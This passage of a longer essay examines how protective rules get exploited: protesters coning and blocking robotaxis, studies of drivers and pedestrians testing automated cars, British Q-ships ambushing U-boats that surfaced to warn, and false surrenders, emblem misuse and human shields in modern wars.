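Stepping off the kerb to make the car brake is deceptive only if the person doesn't intend to cross, because they are then falsely signalling that they will.

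### Cones on bonnets

In July 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel urged San Franciscans to put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise. The group did this dozens of times over a few months, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, and each car stayed put until someone removed the cone. A Mission Local reporter watched the protesters stop two cars within 45 minutes. In the protesters' experience, company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

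Neither company answered questions about why the cones worked, so it is unclear whether they deceived the cars. If the software treated a cone on the bonnet as marking a closed road, the protesters had given it a false signal. But the car may have stopped because there was an unexpected object on its bonnet, in which case the protesters exploited a safety precaution without deceiving the software.

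The protesters wanted to discredit the cars before California's Public Utilities Commission voted on expanding the service, so a penalty on the operators would have helped them. The commission voted 3–1 for expansion anyway. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, as *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recounts. Cruise's mistake led the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to make it halve its fleet, a restriction the protesters' cones had not produced.

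Stopped cars can still endanger people. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 cases in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations. Some of the cars blocked fire stations or did not move for emergency crews. A car that protesters immobilise in the wrong place could delay crews in the same way, although these cases did not involve coning.

### Passengers who can't drive away

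In 2024, according to KQED, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car stayed where it was because there were people in front of it, so the men weren't deceiving it. In a separate case in the AI Incident Database, someone tried to cover a car's sensors while a couple sat inside, which would have blinded the car rather than shown it something false.

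The Washington Post (2024) interviewed four Waymo passengers, three of them women, who described harassment or threats. One realised that another car was following hers but didn't know how to stop the robotaxi from leading her pursuers to her home. An emergency dispatcher told her that police couldn't send a car to a moving vehicle. Her pursuers relied on the robotaxi keeping to its route, and again gave it no false signal.

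*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a more violent case from May 2026. Two vandals attacked a stationary Waymo and shattered its windscreen while a passenger sat in the front seat. For about ten minutes, the passenger could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. The vandals took advantage of the car's immobility and did not need to trick it.

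People who deliberately block robotaxis gain nothing when a regulator fines the operator, but a heavier penalty for hitting a pedestrian helps them indirectly by making the operator even less willing to let the car move.

### Cones and eggs in Denver

After Waymo began service in Denver in September 2026, a man there repeatedly stopped his car in front of its taxis, placed cones around them and threw eggs. Waymo counted at least 30 incidents and spent about $2,000 on cleaning, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). His motive is unknown, though his car came from a fleet available to drivers for Lyft, a competitor.

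The man first stopped the taxi by blocking the road with his own car, which involved no deception. He then put out traffic cones, which came closer to deception because they signaled a closure that no authority had ordered. Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that Waymo's software treats cones as marking areas it must not enter. Since the taxi had already stopped, the false signal only helped to keep it there.

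### Do people push harder against automated cars?

The game of chicken predicts that human drivers will cut in more closely in front of a car that must stop for them. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) tested this with recordings from Waymo's cars, comparing how closely human drivers cut in front of a Waymo and in front of human-driven cars nearby.

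| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers cutting in typically left 2 metres less in front of a Waymo, and most of that difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds. But the most dangerous gaps, under 5 metres, were rarer in front of a Waymo. In 91% of the Waymo cases, the car cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking at that moment.

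Alhuraish and colleagues consider whether drivers are exploiting the Waymo's caution or have learned that it brakes reliably and that a smaller gap is safe enough. Their study leaves out the gaps that drivers turned down, so it can't show directly how willing drivers were to accept a gap of a given size.

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) found that people in a driving simulator were no more willing to overtake a slow car when they thought an approaching car was automated than when they thought a person was driving it. The experiment recorded 3,438 decisions by 30 participants. Software controlled the approaching car throughout, but in one session participants believed that the experimenter was driving it. Americans in the trust game, by contrast, exploited an AI agent.

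Mohammad and colleagues note that earlier studies had mixed results. In two, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of automated cars after researchers told them how such cars behave. Studies that gave no such information found no difference. These results fit the game of chicken, in which pedestrians step out only if they know the car will stop, and suggest that exploitation could increase as people get used to robotaxis.

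In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to make 20 crossings each in front of a small automated vehicle with a safety operator on board. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps. The software chose at random whether to slow down, and became more likely to do so as the vehicle and pedestrian got closer.

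Pedestrians won 57% of the encounters in which they and the vehicle were on course to collide. That figure is weak evidence about real streets, because the experimenter kept adjusting the vehicle's starting point to make the contest close, and there was no human-driven vehicle for comparison. The three emergency stops are more informative, because the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the safety operator and would have been less aggressive without one. They were exploiting the operator, who had to stop the vehicle, rather than the software, which might have kept going.

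### What the replies cost

Remote assistance can help with false signals, since an employee looking through the car's cameras could probably tell a prankster's cone from real roadworks. In 2023, Cruise's remote staff worked several hundred miles from San Francisco and stepped in only when the car requested help. But when a man is standing at the bumper, a camera only confirms that he is there. Staff who could order the car forward might free a trapped passenger, but they would be driving towards a person from a distance, with a limited view.

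Cameras can also identify attackers without making the car drive less safely. But they don't get the passenger out of danger during an attack, and the operator controls the footage. Waymo refused to give the passenger its recording of the May 2026 attack. Barmann reports that San Francisco police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

Prosecution is more likely to deter people here than in the inspection game. Tsebelis argued that harsher punishment fails because the police respond by checking less, but a car that always stops will keep doing so even when fewer people abuse it. Becker's simpler calculation therefore applies. In the crossing game, if stopping a car gains someone 3 and one offender in ten is punished, a penalty above 30 removes the incentive. The penalty need not make the car any more dangerous.

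Prosecuting people who interfere with robotaxis can be hard, because their conduct must be an offence and someone must be willing to pursue it. San Francisco authorities charged a man with felony vandalism in 2025 over four incidents involving Waymos, but Denver prosecutors declined to charge the egg thrower because he had caused no damage. Enforcement can also burden people who have done nothing hostile. Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement as ways to keep traffic moving, and both would restrict ordinary pedestrians.

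**More assertive driving** would reduce the incentive itself, but it would also reduce safety the most. In the model Soni and Fox use, the car always has a small probability of not yielding, which makes its threat credible. By the earlier calculation, a 1 in 1,700 chance would deter a pedestrian who stood to lose 5,000, but not a child who runs into the road without looking. If 100,000 people stepped out without looking, cars would fail to stop for about 60 of them.

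Soni and Fox suggest that cars may be able to rely on the milder threat of coming uncomfortably close to people without touching them. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) instead proposes that automated cars punish drivers who go when it is the car's turn, and describes an online game, set at a narrow bridge, to test the idea.

Waymo's cars have already shown the danger of ignoring genuine signals. In *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger told ABC7 that his taxi drove through the cones of a motorway construction zone in May and then sped up. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that in November another Waymo tried to pass patrol cars holding back traffic while crews cleared debris. A car that responded less to cones would make such errors more often,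 though there is no sign that Waymo had made these cars more assertive to deter bullies.

Stopping has risks too. In August 2026 a driver in Denver rear-ended a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Police cited the driver for following too closely.

Better recognition could help a robotaxi both obey real road closures marked with cones and ignore fake ones. It can't help in the same way with people, because the car must stop for everyone, including harassers.

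### Incidents without a rate

Waymo's investigator reported only seven of the 30 or more Denver episodes to the police, so police records alone would give a much lower count. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the company's cars drive about 4 million miles a week without a driver. Thirty episodes since September is therefore at most about one per million miles across the fleet. But one man apparently caused them all in one city, so the rate there could be far higher. A fair comparison with human-driven taxis would also require data on how often people block or egg them.

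The kind of exploitation Millard-Ball predicts is even less likely to appear in these reports. If a pedestrian steps out because the approaching car is a Waymo, the car slows down and nobody calls the police. The operator's logs might record the braking, but outsiders can't normally see them. In July 2026, after Waymos blocked streets during Independence Day celebrations, San Francisco's mayor asked for more "operational transparency". Logs from cities where robotaxis arrived in different years could show whether pedestrians step out more often once they learn that the cars will stop.

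## Disguised warships and the rule that submarines must warn merchant ships

A robotaxi operator can't ignore pedestrians just because some of them abuse its caution, but a country at war can more easily abandon a rule that its enemy exploits. In the First World War, international law required German submarines to warn a merchant ship before sinking it. Britain disguised warships as merchant ships to ambush submarines that surfaced to give the warning. In 1917 Germany stopped giving warnings altogether, and by some accounts the disguised ships were to blame.

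### Why surfacing was dangerous

The duty to warn was part of the prize rules, or cruiser rules, which governed attacks on trade at sea. Abbatiello (2016) explains in *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* that a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety. The warship could take the crew aboard, have some of its own sailors steer the captured ship to a friendly port, or put the crew in lifeboats near land. A submarine had no room for prisoners and few sailors to spare, so U-boats usually surfaced, let the merchant crew get into lifeboats, and sank the ship with gunfire or bombs.

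A submarine lost its main protection, concealment, when it surfaced. Early U-boats had such light guns that even a lightly armed merchant ship could outgun them, according to historian Mark Karau's article *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online.

U-boats surfaced to save torpedoes as well as to obey the law, and the ambushes exploited this habit. Coder (2000) notes in *Q-Ships of the Great War* that a U-boat carried only 8 to 12 torpedoes, so its commander preferred to save them for valuable targets.

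On 26 November 1914 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, ordered the use of a small steamer with two hidden guns to trap a submarine that was sinking ships by gunfire off Le Havre. Such decoys became known as Q-ships. Dockyards hid the guns behind hinged panels, dummy lifeboats and empty crates that fell away at the pull of a lever. Small, ordinary cargo ships made the best decoys because they were worth sinking but not worth using a torpedo on. Q-ship crews wore second-hand civilian clothes, and the navy banned its own flannel underwear in case a German saw it on a washing line.

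If a submarine opened fire, the disguised ship's captain stopped the engines and sent part of the crew, the "panic party", into the lifeboats. They shouted, tripped over each other and sometimes left a man behind to call for rescue. The Western Front Association's *Pantomime at Sea* says they might also evacuate a stuffed parrot in a cage. Meanwhile, the gunners stayed hidden and waited for the submarine to come closer.

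### The *Prince Charles* and U-36

In July 1915 the *Prince Charles*, a small coal ship, became the first Q-ship to sink a submarine without help. Coder describes the engagement:

1. About 120 miles west of Orkney, the British crew sighted U-36 on the surface. The Germans were preparing to board a Danish steamer, but left it to chase the *Prince Charles*.
2. The British commander, Lieutenant William Mark-Wardlaw, stopped the engines and ordered the panic party into the boats.
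3. U-36 fired from about 600 yards and missed by a few yards. It then stopped and turned its side towards the *Prince Charles*, still firing.
4. Mark-Wardlaw's crew uncovered their guns, raised the white ensign (the Royal Navy's flag) and fired. Their first shells missed, but the German gunners ran for shelter and the submarine tried to dive.
5. From 300 yards, the British scored a direct hit. U-36 sank stern first, and the British captured 15 survivors, including the commander.

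The German commander failed to detect a deception. The prize rules let a submarine check a suspicious ship by stopping and searching it. Unlike a check in the inspection game, this search was most dangerous when the ship was a disguised warship, because it brought the submarine within range of the hidden guns.

Germany and the United States had argued about this months earlier. In a note of 10 February 1915, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Strict Accountability*, the US government said that the right to visit and search ships existed to settle doubts about false flags. Gerard's *File No. 763.72/1481*, a telegram from the US ambassador in Berlin, contains Germany's reply that a search would usually be impossible because a disguised English ship might attack and destroy the submarine.

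### Fewer victories and heavier losses

The naval history site *World War 1 at Sea* breaks down the campaign by year. Its figures are approximate, and the last column leaves out convoy escorts and small fishing and sailing vessels.

| Year | Q-ships entering service | U-boats confirmed sunk | Converted merchant ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1915 | 29 | 6 | 0 |
| 1916 | 41 | 3 | 2 |
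| 1917 | 95 | 6 | 12 |
| 1918 | 25 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 193 | 15 | 17 |

All six victories in 1915 came between 23 June and 24 September. They make up 40% of the confirmed total, and by some counts about half of all victories came in those months. In two of the six, a decoy trawler lured the U-boat and a British submarine sank it.

Historians disagree about how many U-boats the Q-ships sank and how many Q-ships were lost. Coder counts fewer than 14 U-boats sunk in just over 70 engagements, and about 27 Q-ships lost. Roads to the Great War (2015), citing the BBC, gives 15 U-boats and 44 Q-ships. Langenberg, who calls the records "nebulous and conflicting", suggests about 15 and perhaps 38. Other estimates put the number of engagements at about 150. Some of the disagreement comes from secrecy, and more comes from differing definitions. For example, some lists include ships that sank after returning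 to other duties, and some leave out victories by armed trawlers.

According to Langenberg, Q-ships became less effective partly because submarine crews that escaped an ambush quickly spread the news. Commanders learned to circle a ship underwater and look through the periscope for hinged panels. They also approached from directly ahead or behind, where the hidden guns were hard to aim, or fired from beyond the guns' range. By 1917 many torpedoed ships without surfacing.

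Q-ship crews then had to take greater risks to pass as merchant sailors. They filled their holds with timber to stay afloat after a torpedo hit, and some captains deliberately steered into a torpedo's path. In February 1917 a torpedo hit Commander Gordon Campbell's *Farnborough*. The ship still sank U-83, but the damage nearly sank the *Farnborough*.

Campbell was less successful that August in the *Dunraven*. UC-71 shelled the ship from long range and set it on fire. An explosion threw one of the guns and its crew into the air, exposing the disguise. Campbell kept up the pretence anyway, sending a second panic party overboard and then, after a torpedo hit, a third. The submarine shelled the ship again and left after about three hours. The *Dunraven* sank while a destroyer was towing it home.

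After Britain adopted convoys in spring 1917, a merchant ship sailing alone looked suspicious, which made the disguise even less convincing. Coder reports no Q-ship victories after September 1917.

Britain's attempts at deception did not decline as they became less successful. Nearly half of all Q-ships entered service in 1917, the year Germany stopped giving warnings, even though the compliance paradox implies that disguise should become less attractive when the enemy stops honouring the status it imitates. Britain may have been desperate for any defence, since U-boats sank about 860,000 tons of shipping that April. The 1917 count also overstates the growth in decoys, because 36 of the 95 new Q-ships were convoy escorts, some of which did ordinary escort work.

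Sinkings are an incomplete measure of what Q-ships achieved. They also damaged other submarines, and commanders may have left some real merchant ships alone for fear of a trap, though Coder considers that deterrent effect impossible to measure. U-boats that switched to torpedoes ran out of them sooner and went home earlier. But the switch also deprived real merchant crews of the chance to reach their lifeboats before an attack.

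### A lawful disguise that destroyed trust

Naval custom allowed a warship to sail under a false flag if it raised its own before firing, so the British regarded Q-ships as a lawful ruse rather than what lawyers now call perfidy. By September 1915 the Royal Navy had formally commissioned all its Q-ships as warships, to give Germany less reason to treat captured crews as civilians who had taken up arms. Still, the International Churchill Society (2015) writes that when the German Navy learned of the decoys, it declared their crews pirates who would be shot.

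The flag gave a U-boat commander almost no warning. Q-ship captains had orders to let the submarine come as close as possible and to raise the flag as they opened fire, when the commander had already relied on the disguise. Raising the flag could make the attack lawful, but it didn't help the next commander judge whether a ship that looked harmless was safe to approach.

Distrust grew after the Baralong incident of 19 August 1915. The Q-ship *Baralong* approached U-27 while the submarine was shelling an abandoned British freighter, the *Nicosian*. The *Baralong* flew the American flag and a signal that it was saving lives. It sank U-27, and its crew then shot survivors trying to board the freighter. Coder writes that the British captain feared the survivors would sink the freighter, and that accounts of the killings vary. Germany demanded a murder trial.

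Shooting survivors was a separate wrong from the disguise, and claiming to be on a rescue mission went further than flying a false flag. But the Germans learned of the decoys and the killings together, when American witnesses from the *Nicosian* made the incident public. Coder concludes that the affair hardened U-boat commanders' attitudes.

### Did Q-ships cause unrestricted submarine warfare?

Unrestricted submarine warfare meant sinking merchant ships without warning. According to Karau, Q-ships, armed merchant ships and false neutral flags prompted Germany to adopt it in February 1915, and Germany cited the British blockade as its justification. Given the dates, Q-ships were probably not the main cause.

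| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 November 1914 | Admiral Tirpitz, the head of Germany's Navy Office, tells a journalist that U-boats could blockade Britain |
| 26 November 1914 | Churchill orders a decoy ship |
| 4 February 1915 | Germany declares a war zone around Britain and Ireland, to take effect on 18 February |
| 23 June 1915 | A decoy trawler and a British submarine achieve the first confirmed Q-ship success |
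| September 1915 | Germany ends the first campaign after American protests |
| 1 March 1916 | Germany begins a second campaign |
| 24 April 1916 | Germany orders its navy to follow the prize rules again |
| 1 February 1917 | Germany begins the final unrestricted campaign |

When Germany declared the first war zone, few Q-ships were in service and none had sunk a submarine. Herwig shows in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that Tirpitz was already considering a submarine blockade five days before Churchill's order. According to the US State Department's *File No. 763.72/1579*, Britain also told the United States that U-boats had torpedoed two merchant ships without warning on 30 January, before Germany had announced any change of policy.

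Germany gave other reasons. The *German Admiralty Declaration, 4 February 1915* blames a British order of 31 January telling merchant ships to misuse neutral flags. In the note that Gerard forwarded later that month, Germany complained mainly about the blockade, which it described as an attempt to starve German civilians. It also objected to America's arms trade with Germany's enemies and to British orders for armed merchant ships to resist submarines. The note doesn't prove Germany's motive, since governments choose reasons that suit them. But it doesn't mention a special fleet of decoys, and Coder writes that Germany made no comment on Q-ships before the Baralong incident.

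Germany's decision in September 1915 is stronger evidence. That summer was the Q-ships' most successful, so fear of them should have made Germany less willing to give warnings. But the United States had threatened to break off relations after a U-boat sank the liner *Arabic* and killed three Americans. Germany confined its U-boats around Britain to the North Sea, had them follow the prize rules there, and moved its main effort to the Mediterranean.

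The arming of merchant ships mattered more in 1916. In January, according to the US State Department's *Neutral rights*, the United States proposed that submarines follow the rules and merchant ships give up their guns. On 10 February Germany announced that it would treat armed merchant ships as belligerents. Guns made surfacing more dangerous for submarines, but they also gave the German navy an argument for a campaign it already wanted. In a memoir reproduced by War Times Journal, Admiral Scheer calls the decision "a kind of payment on account" after the government had rejected a wider campaign.

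By the end of 1916 the German navy had a plan to win the war with submarines. Admiral Holtzendorff, chief of the naval staff, promised that unrestricted attacks would force Britain to seek peace within five months. The plan was to sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month at first, and Holtzendorff accepted that this might bring the United States into the war. Germany's leaders approved the plan on 9 January 1917. Herwig attributes their decision to several motives, including fear of another winter of war, faith in a new weapon and a wish to retaliate against Britain for the blockade, but he does not list Q-ships among them.

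The historian Trevor Wilson, in a passage reproduced on the blog Wiser Today (2010), gives Q-ships a smaller role, as one of several pressures on Germany to change its tactics. In his account, Q-ships and armed merchant ships made surface attacks riskier and less rewarding, while newer U-boats carried more torpedoes and could make more attacks from underwater. Germany's leaders still had to decide that the gains were worth the risk of angering neutral countries. The case shows that Britain exploited a protective rule and that U-boat commanders adapted, but so many causes acted together that we can't tell whether the rule would have survived without Q-ships.

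The threshold from the convoy calculation helps separate these pressures. Suppose that surfacing beside a trap is on average 49 times as bad for Germany as torpedoing a genuine merchant ship without warning. Attacking without warning becomes the better choice once more than 2% of ships are traps. If an American threat makes an attack without warning ten times as bad for Germany, the threshold rises to about 17%.

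Q-ships and hidden guns made a larger share of merchant ships dangerous to submarines, but Germany's official policy followed the threat from the United States more closely. Germany restored the rules when that threat was serious in 1915 and 1916, and abandoned them when its leaders decided that Britain would collapse before American troops could make a difference.

Individual U-boat commanders had more reason to think about traps. Coder writes that before 1917 U-boats commonly surfaced and gave crews time to reach their lifeboats. By the end of 1916, however, attacks without warning had again become frequent in the Atlantic and the North Sea, although Germany had not yet formally abandoned the rules. Encounters with Q-ships (disguised warships) and armed merchant ships may have contributed to that change, but naval leaders were also pressing for a harsher campaign.

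## False surrender, misused emblems and human shields

Germany eventually stopped warning merchant ships before sinking them. In more recent wars, fighters have posed as aid workers, pretended to surrender and sheltered behind civilians. In several well-documented cases, the forces they exploited became more cautious but still followed the rule that had been used against them. Much of the harm or risk fell on people who had no part in these tactics, such as civilians, real aid workers and soldiers who meant to surrender.

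### A rescue disguised as an aid mission

In 2008 the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla group, was holding the politician Ingrid Betancourt and other hostages in the jungle. An armed rescue would have been dangerous. ARSOF History, a US Army journal, describes an earlier attempt in which a FARC commander heard the helicopters and ordered his captives shot, and ten of them died.

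The US Army lawyer John Dehn, in *Permissible Perfidy?* (2008), gives the generally accepted account of what the government did instead. On 2 July a FARC commander known as César brought 15 hostages to a clearing, expecting an international aid group to fly them to another camp. Similar groups had collected hostages in earlier handovers. The white helicopter that landed carried soldiers and intelligence agents posing as aid workers and a television crew. It took off 22 minutes later with the hostages, César and a second guerrilla. The agents then overpowered both guerrillas, and nobody died in the operation.

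FARC showed little respect for the law of war and kidnapped politicians for leverage. It dealt with aid groups because it needed someone to carry out handovers. The compliance paradox concerns opponents who honour protected status out of duty, but those who honour it only because it is useful can fall for the same trick.

One of the agents wore a bib with the emblem of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). President Álvaro Uribe apologised and said that the man had put it on in a panic as the helicopter was landing. A CNN report reprinted in the ICRC's *Colombia, Misuse of the Emblem* cites a military source who said that photographs of the bib were taken before take-off. A video broadcast in August also showed the bib before the operation began, and Human Rights Watch (2008) said this suggested deliberate misuse. Inter Press Service reported that the government then announced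 a new inquiry and cancelled the team's medals.

Dehn argues that the operation had a legal problem besides the bib. Inventing an aid group was a lawful ruse as long as it served only to free hostages, but using it to capture two guerrillas appears to fit the definition of perfidy. Yet governments and human rights organisations welcomed the operation, and later criticised almost only the use of the emblem. Dehn suggests that they may have seen the captures as illegal but legitimate, and warns that this attitude puts real aid workers at greater risk. Press-freedom groups made a similar complaint about the fake television crew. The defence minister, Juan Manuel Santos, called it a "minor aspect" of the mission, according to The Washington Times (2008).

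FARC kept dealing with the real ICRC after the rescue. Three weeks later, it asked the organisation to collect eight civilians whom FARC had held since 17 July, according to the ICRC's *Colombia* (2008). FARC initiated the contact itself, which is safer than trusting strangers who arrive in a white helicopter, just as a bank is safer calling a customer than trusting an incoming call.

FARC released six more captives through the ICRC in February 2009, after the government had agreed to suspend all military activity in the area. The ICRC's *Colombia* (2009) recounts that delegates heard an aircraft overhead during the first handover, which caused "considerable tension" until the ICRC complained to Santos and the flights stopped. These releases show that the emblem kept some of its value in Colombia, but not whether FARC became less willing to admit aid groups it didn't already know.

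### White flags in Kuwait's war and in Ukraine

The US Defense Department's account of the 1991 Gulf War, reprinted in the *Digest of United States Practice in International Law*, describes two false surrenders during the battle of Khafji in Saudi Arabia. In one, Iraqi soldiers waved a white flag and laid down their weapons. When a Saudi patrol came forward to accept their surrender, Iraqi troops hidden in buildings on both sides of the street opened fire. In the other, an Iraqi officer who approached with his hands up drew a pistol from his boot, fired, and died in the fighting that followed.

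The Saudi patrol had to expose itself to find out whether the signal was genuine, as the submarine commanders did when they surfaced to search a suspicious ship. The Defense Department reports that the incidents made coalition troops more cautious when the ground offensive began but had no major effect on operations. It found no sign that Iraq's leaders had ordered the tricks. It also rejected media speculation that Iraqi tanks had feigned surrender by entering Khafji with their guns pointing backwards, because a reversed turret is not a recognised sign of surrender.

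Soldiers who sincerely surrender can suffer for someone else's deception. In November 2022 Ukrainian troops recaptured the village of Makiivka. The Moscow Times' *Visual Investigation Details Captive Russian Troops' Deaths By Shooting* (2022) describes a video of ten apparently unarmed Russians lying face down in a farmyard. Another Russian then opened fire on the Ukrainians. According to The Irish Times' *Videos suggest captive Russian soldiers were killed at close range* (2022), the video cuts off, and a second one, filmed from the air, shows the Russians apparently dead, most of them where they had been lying.

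Russia accused Ukraine of killing prisoners of war. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group reported that a Ukrainian regional prosecutor classified the incident as perfidy by the Russians, alleging that they had only pretended to surrender. The National (2022) reported that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, considered the footage very likely authentic and stressed that summarily executing soldiers who have surrendered is a war crime. Ukraine opened a criminal investigation. If the gunman acted alone, the men on the ground had not deceived anyone.

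### Civilians as cover in Iraq

Using human shields usually involves no false signal. The civilians are real, so verifying who they are doesn't solve the attacker's problem. *Unsettling Effects of the Human Shield Concept* points out that civilians are more effective as shields the more the enemy values them, so the compliance paradox arises here even without deception.

Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Ground War* collected accounts from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where paramilitary fighters known as fedayeen fought alongside the Iraqi army.

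| What Iraqi fighters did | How US forces responded | Result | Who described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brought two women and a child out of a building in Najaf | Held fire | The women broke free, the fighter started shooting and US troops killed him | A US colonel |
| Lined up civilians in front of vehicles at a bridge | Stopped firing | The vehicles could advance | The same colonel |
| Pulled up beside a family's car in Najaf when a helicopter appeared | Fired | Seven civilians died in their car | A local taxi driver |
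| Fired from the Imam Ali Mosque in Najaf | Did not return fire | The fighters could shoot without being shot at | A local merchant |
| Fought from the Abu Hanifa mosque in Baghdad | Fought back for about eight hours | Ten civilians died | One of the fighters |

Human Rights Watch could not confirm the soldiers' stories with non-military witnesses, although it thought their detail and number suggested a pattern. It also could not interview members of the Iraqi armed forces. The accounts from local people are stronger evidence on this point, since local people had less reason than the soldiers to excuse American conduct.

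The fedayeen also abused the red crescent, which has the same legal protection as the red cross. A paramedic in Najaf said armed fighters had climbed into ambulances and used them as cover to reach the battle. A US Marine officer said his troops had come under fire from ambulances on one or two nights. This put real ambulance crews at risk, because the Marines might no longer hold their fire.

### The competing claims about Gaza

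The facts are more disputed in Gaza. Rubinstein and Roznai (2011), in *Human shields in modern armed conflicts*, report each side's allegations about the 2008–09 war. Israel said that Hamas fighters had dressed like civilians and fired rockets and mortars from occupied civilian buildings. It also said that when it warned of a strike, Hamas called on people to gather at the target. Hamas replied that it had no choice but to fight in crowded areas because Israel had sealed off the territory. It also accused Israeli soldiers of using Palestinian men as shields by forcing them to do dangerous military tasks.

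An attacker can benefit from accusing its enemy of using human shields. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that this accusation has protected Israel from scrutiny, and blames the destruction in Gaza on Israeli policy and military conduct. Rubinstein and Roznai, two Israeli legal scholars, stress the opposite problem, arguing that the side using shields gains whether or not its enemy attacks. If the enemy holds back, the target survives, and if the enemy attacks, pictures of dead civilians weaken support for the enemy's war.

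The second gain resembles a penalty the adversary wants the deployer to suffer. But in Humphreys's model, rebels benefit from deliberately drawing fire only under restrictive conditions.

### Why shields protect a depot but not a missile launcher

The law permits some attacks that will kill civilians, but the principle of proportionality forbids those whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In *The Paradox of Using Human Shields in War* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014), the ethicist Michael Gross argues that this rule limits what human shields can protect. A crowd can't protect a missile launcher that is about to fire, but it can protect an arms depot or a single militant, because the attacker has other depots to choose from and gains little from destroying this one.

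The law sets no numbers, but suppose a commander would accept two expected civilian deaths to destroy a depot and 20 to destroy a launcher. If an attack would kill everyone nearby, placing five civilians at each target protects the depot but not the launcher. If a more precise weapon would kill only one of the five, they no longer protect the depot either. Precision therefore reduces the value of shields without weakening the legal protection of civilians.

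Gross's evidence includes clips released by Israel from the 2008–09 war, in which its forces held back each time civilians appeared. An army has more reason to publish the strikes it cancelled than the ones it carried out, so we can't tell from the clips how often shielding worked. Shielding also works only if the attacker notices the civilians and is willing to hold back. In the Najaf helicopter attack, the family beside the target did not prevent the strike, even though the target was only a militia car.

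Gross also argues that some shielding is morally permissible if the civilians consent, or if a guerrilla movement conscripts them fairly and keeps them safe, although the law makes no exception for either case.

### Should shields lose some of their protection?

Rubinstein and Roznai argue that the current application of the law rewards shielding and puts civilians in more danger. Dorf (2014), in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law and in Domestic Criminal Law*, summarises the changes they propose. The law would state more clearly that using shields is a serious war crime. People who volunteered as shields would no longer count as civilians when a commander judged proportionality, but anyone whose motives were uncertain would count as an involuntary shield. Involuntary shields would keep a weaker form of protection, with the limit on civilian casualties rising from the normal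 X to X plus Y.

In the depot example, raising the limit from two deaths to four means that a group needs five civilians to protect the depot instead of three. A group that can easily gather five will put more people at risk and keep its depot. A group that can find only three may give up on shielding, as the reformers hope, or it may try anyway, and the attack can then lawfully kill all three. The change saves lives only if enough groups give up.

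Artz (2012), in *A Chink in the Armor*, goes further and argues that human shields should never prevent an attack on a military target. She compares insurgents to gamblers at a slot machine, who keep playing because it pays out occasionally. Insurgents keep using shields because some armies hold back, though others don't. If shielding never worked, she thinks insurgents would stop. She accepts that this policy would do harm before the practice died out.

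Dorf doubts that Artz's proposal would even deter shielding. Many countries would still hold back for moral reasons or to protect their reputation, so shielding would still sometimes work. Rubinstein and Roznai's diagnosis suggests another problem. Attacking every time would stop shields from saving the target, but it would give the shielding side more pictures of dead civilians.

Opponents of relaxing the rules also object that doing so punishes the wrong people. A civilian whom fighters force onto a roof has broken no law, and fighters willing to do that may not care if the law protects that civilian less. *What we talk about when we talk about human shields* argues that if an army can blame every death on the side using shields, almost anyone in the area becomes a lawful target and the category of civilian loses its meaning.

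Dorf compares the problem with ordinary criminal law. Suppose an attacker aims a gun at you while using an innocent person as a shield, and you can save yourself only by shooting through that person. Dorf concludes that New York law gives you no defence for killing the innocent person, even if shooting would save a hundred others. The law of war already allows more harm to bystanders than this, so in his view anyone who wants to allow still more because of shielding needs a further argument. The reformers could appeal to a state's duty to defend its people in war, but they would still have to explain why that duty justifies a looser rule for shields than for other civilians.

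Punishing the people who use shields avoids this dispute. In 1995, UN peacekeepers in Bosnia were held at ammunition bunkers, a radar site and a communications centre to deter NATO air strikes. *Addressing the Use of Human Shields* (Vestner, 2019) reports that the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated this as a war crime. The tribunal sentenced two men in another case to 20 and 18 years in prison for crimes that included forcing detainees to act as shields. It later ruled that using detainees as shields is a violation even if none of them is harmed. Vestner also suggests that states refuse money and supplies to groups that use shields. This could deter groups whose leaders don't expect to stand trial.

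### Punishing a false surrender that fails

The ban on perfidy covers killing, injuring or capturing an enemy, so a failed deception may not violate it. At Khafji, the Iraqi officer with the hidden pistol would not have completed the offence if his shot missed. The law professor Geoffrey Corn argues in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) that recognising attempts as unlawful would strengthen deterrence. A false surrender endangers people who really want to surrender, whether or not the shot hits anyone.

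Corn adds that the law's other incentives are weak for some fighters. Soldiers who distinguish themselves from civilians and obey the laws of war can't be prosecuted merely for fighting. Members of armed groups in a civil war have no such immunity however they behave, so they have less to lose by disguising themselves.

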